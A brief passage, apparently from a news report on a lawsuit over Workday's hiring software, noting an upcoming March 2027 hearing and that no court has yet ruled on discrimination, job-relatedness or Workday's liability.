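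Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software put any group at a disadvantage, whether its scores are related to the jobs, or whether Workday is liable for rejections by the employers that use it.
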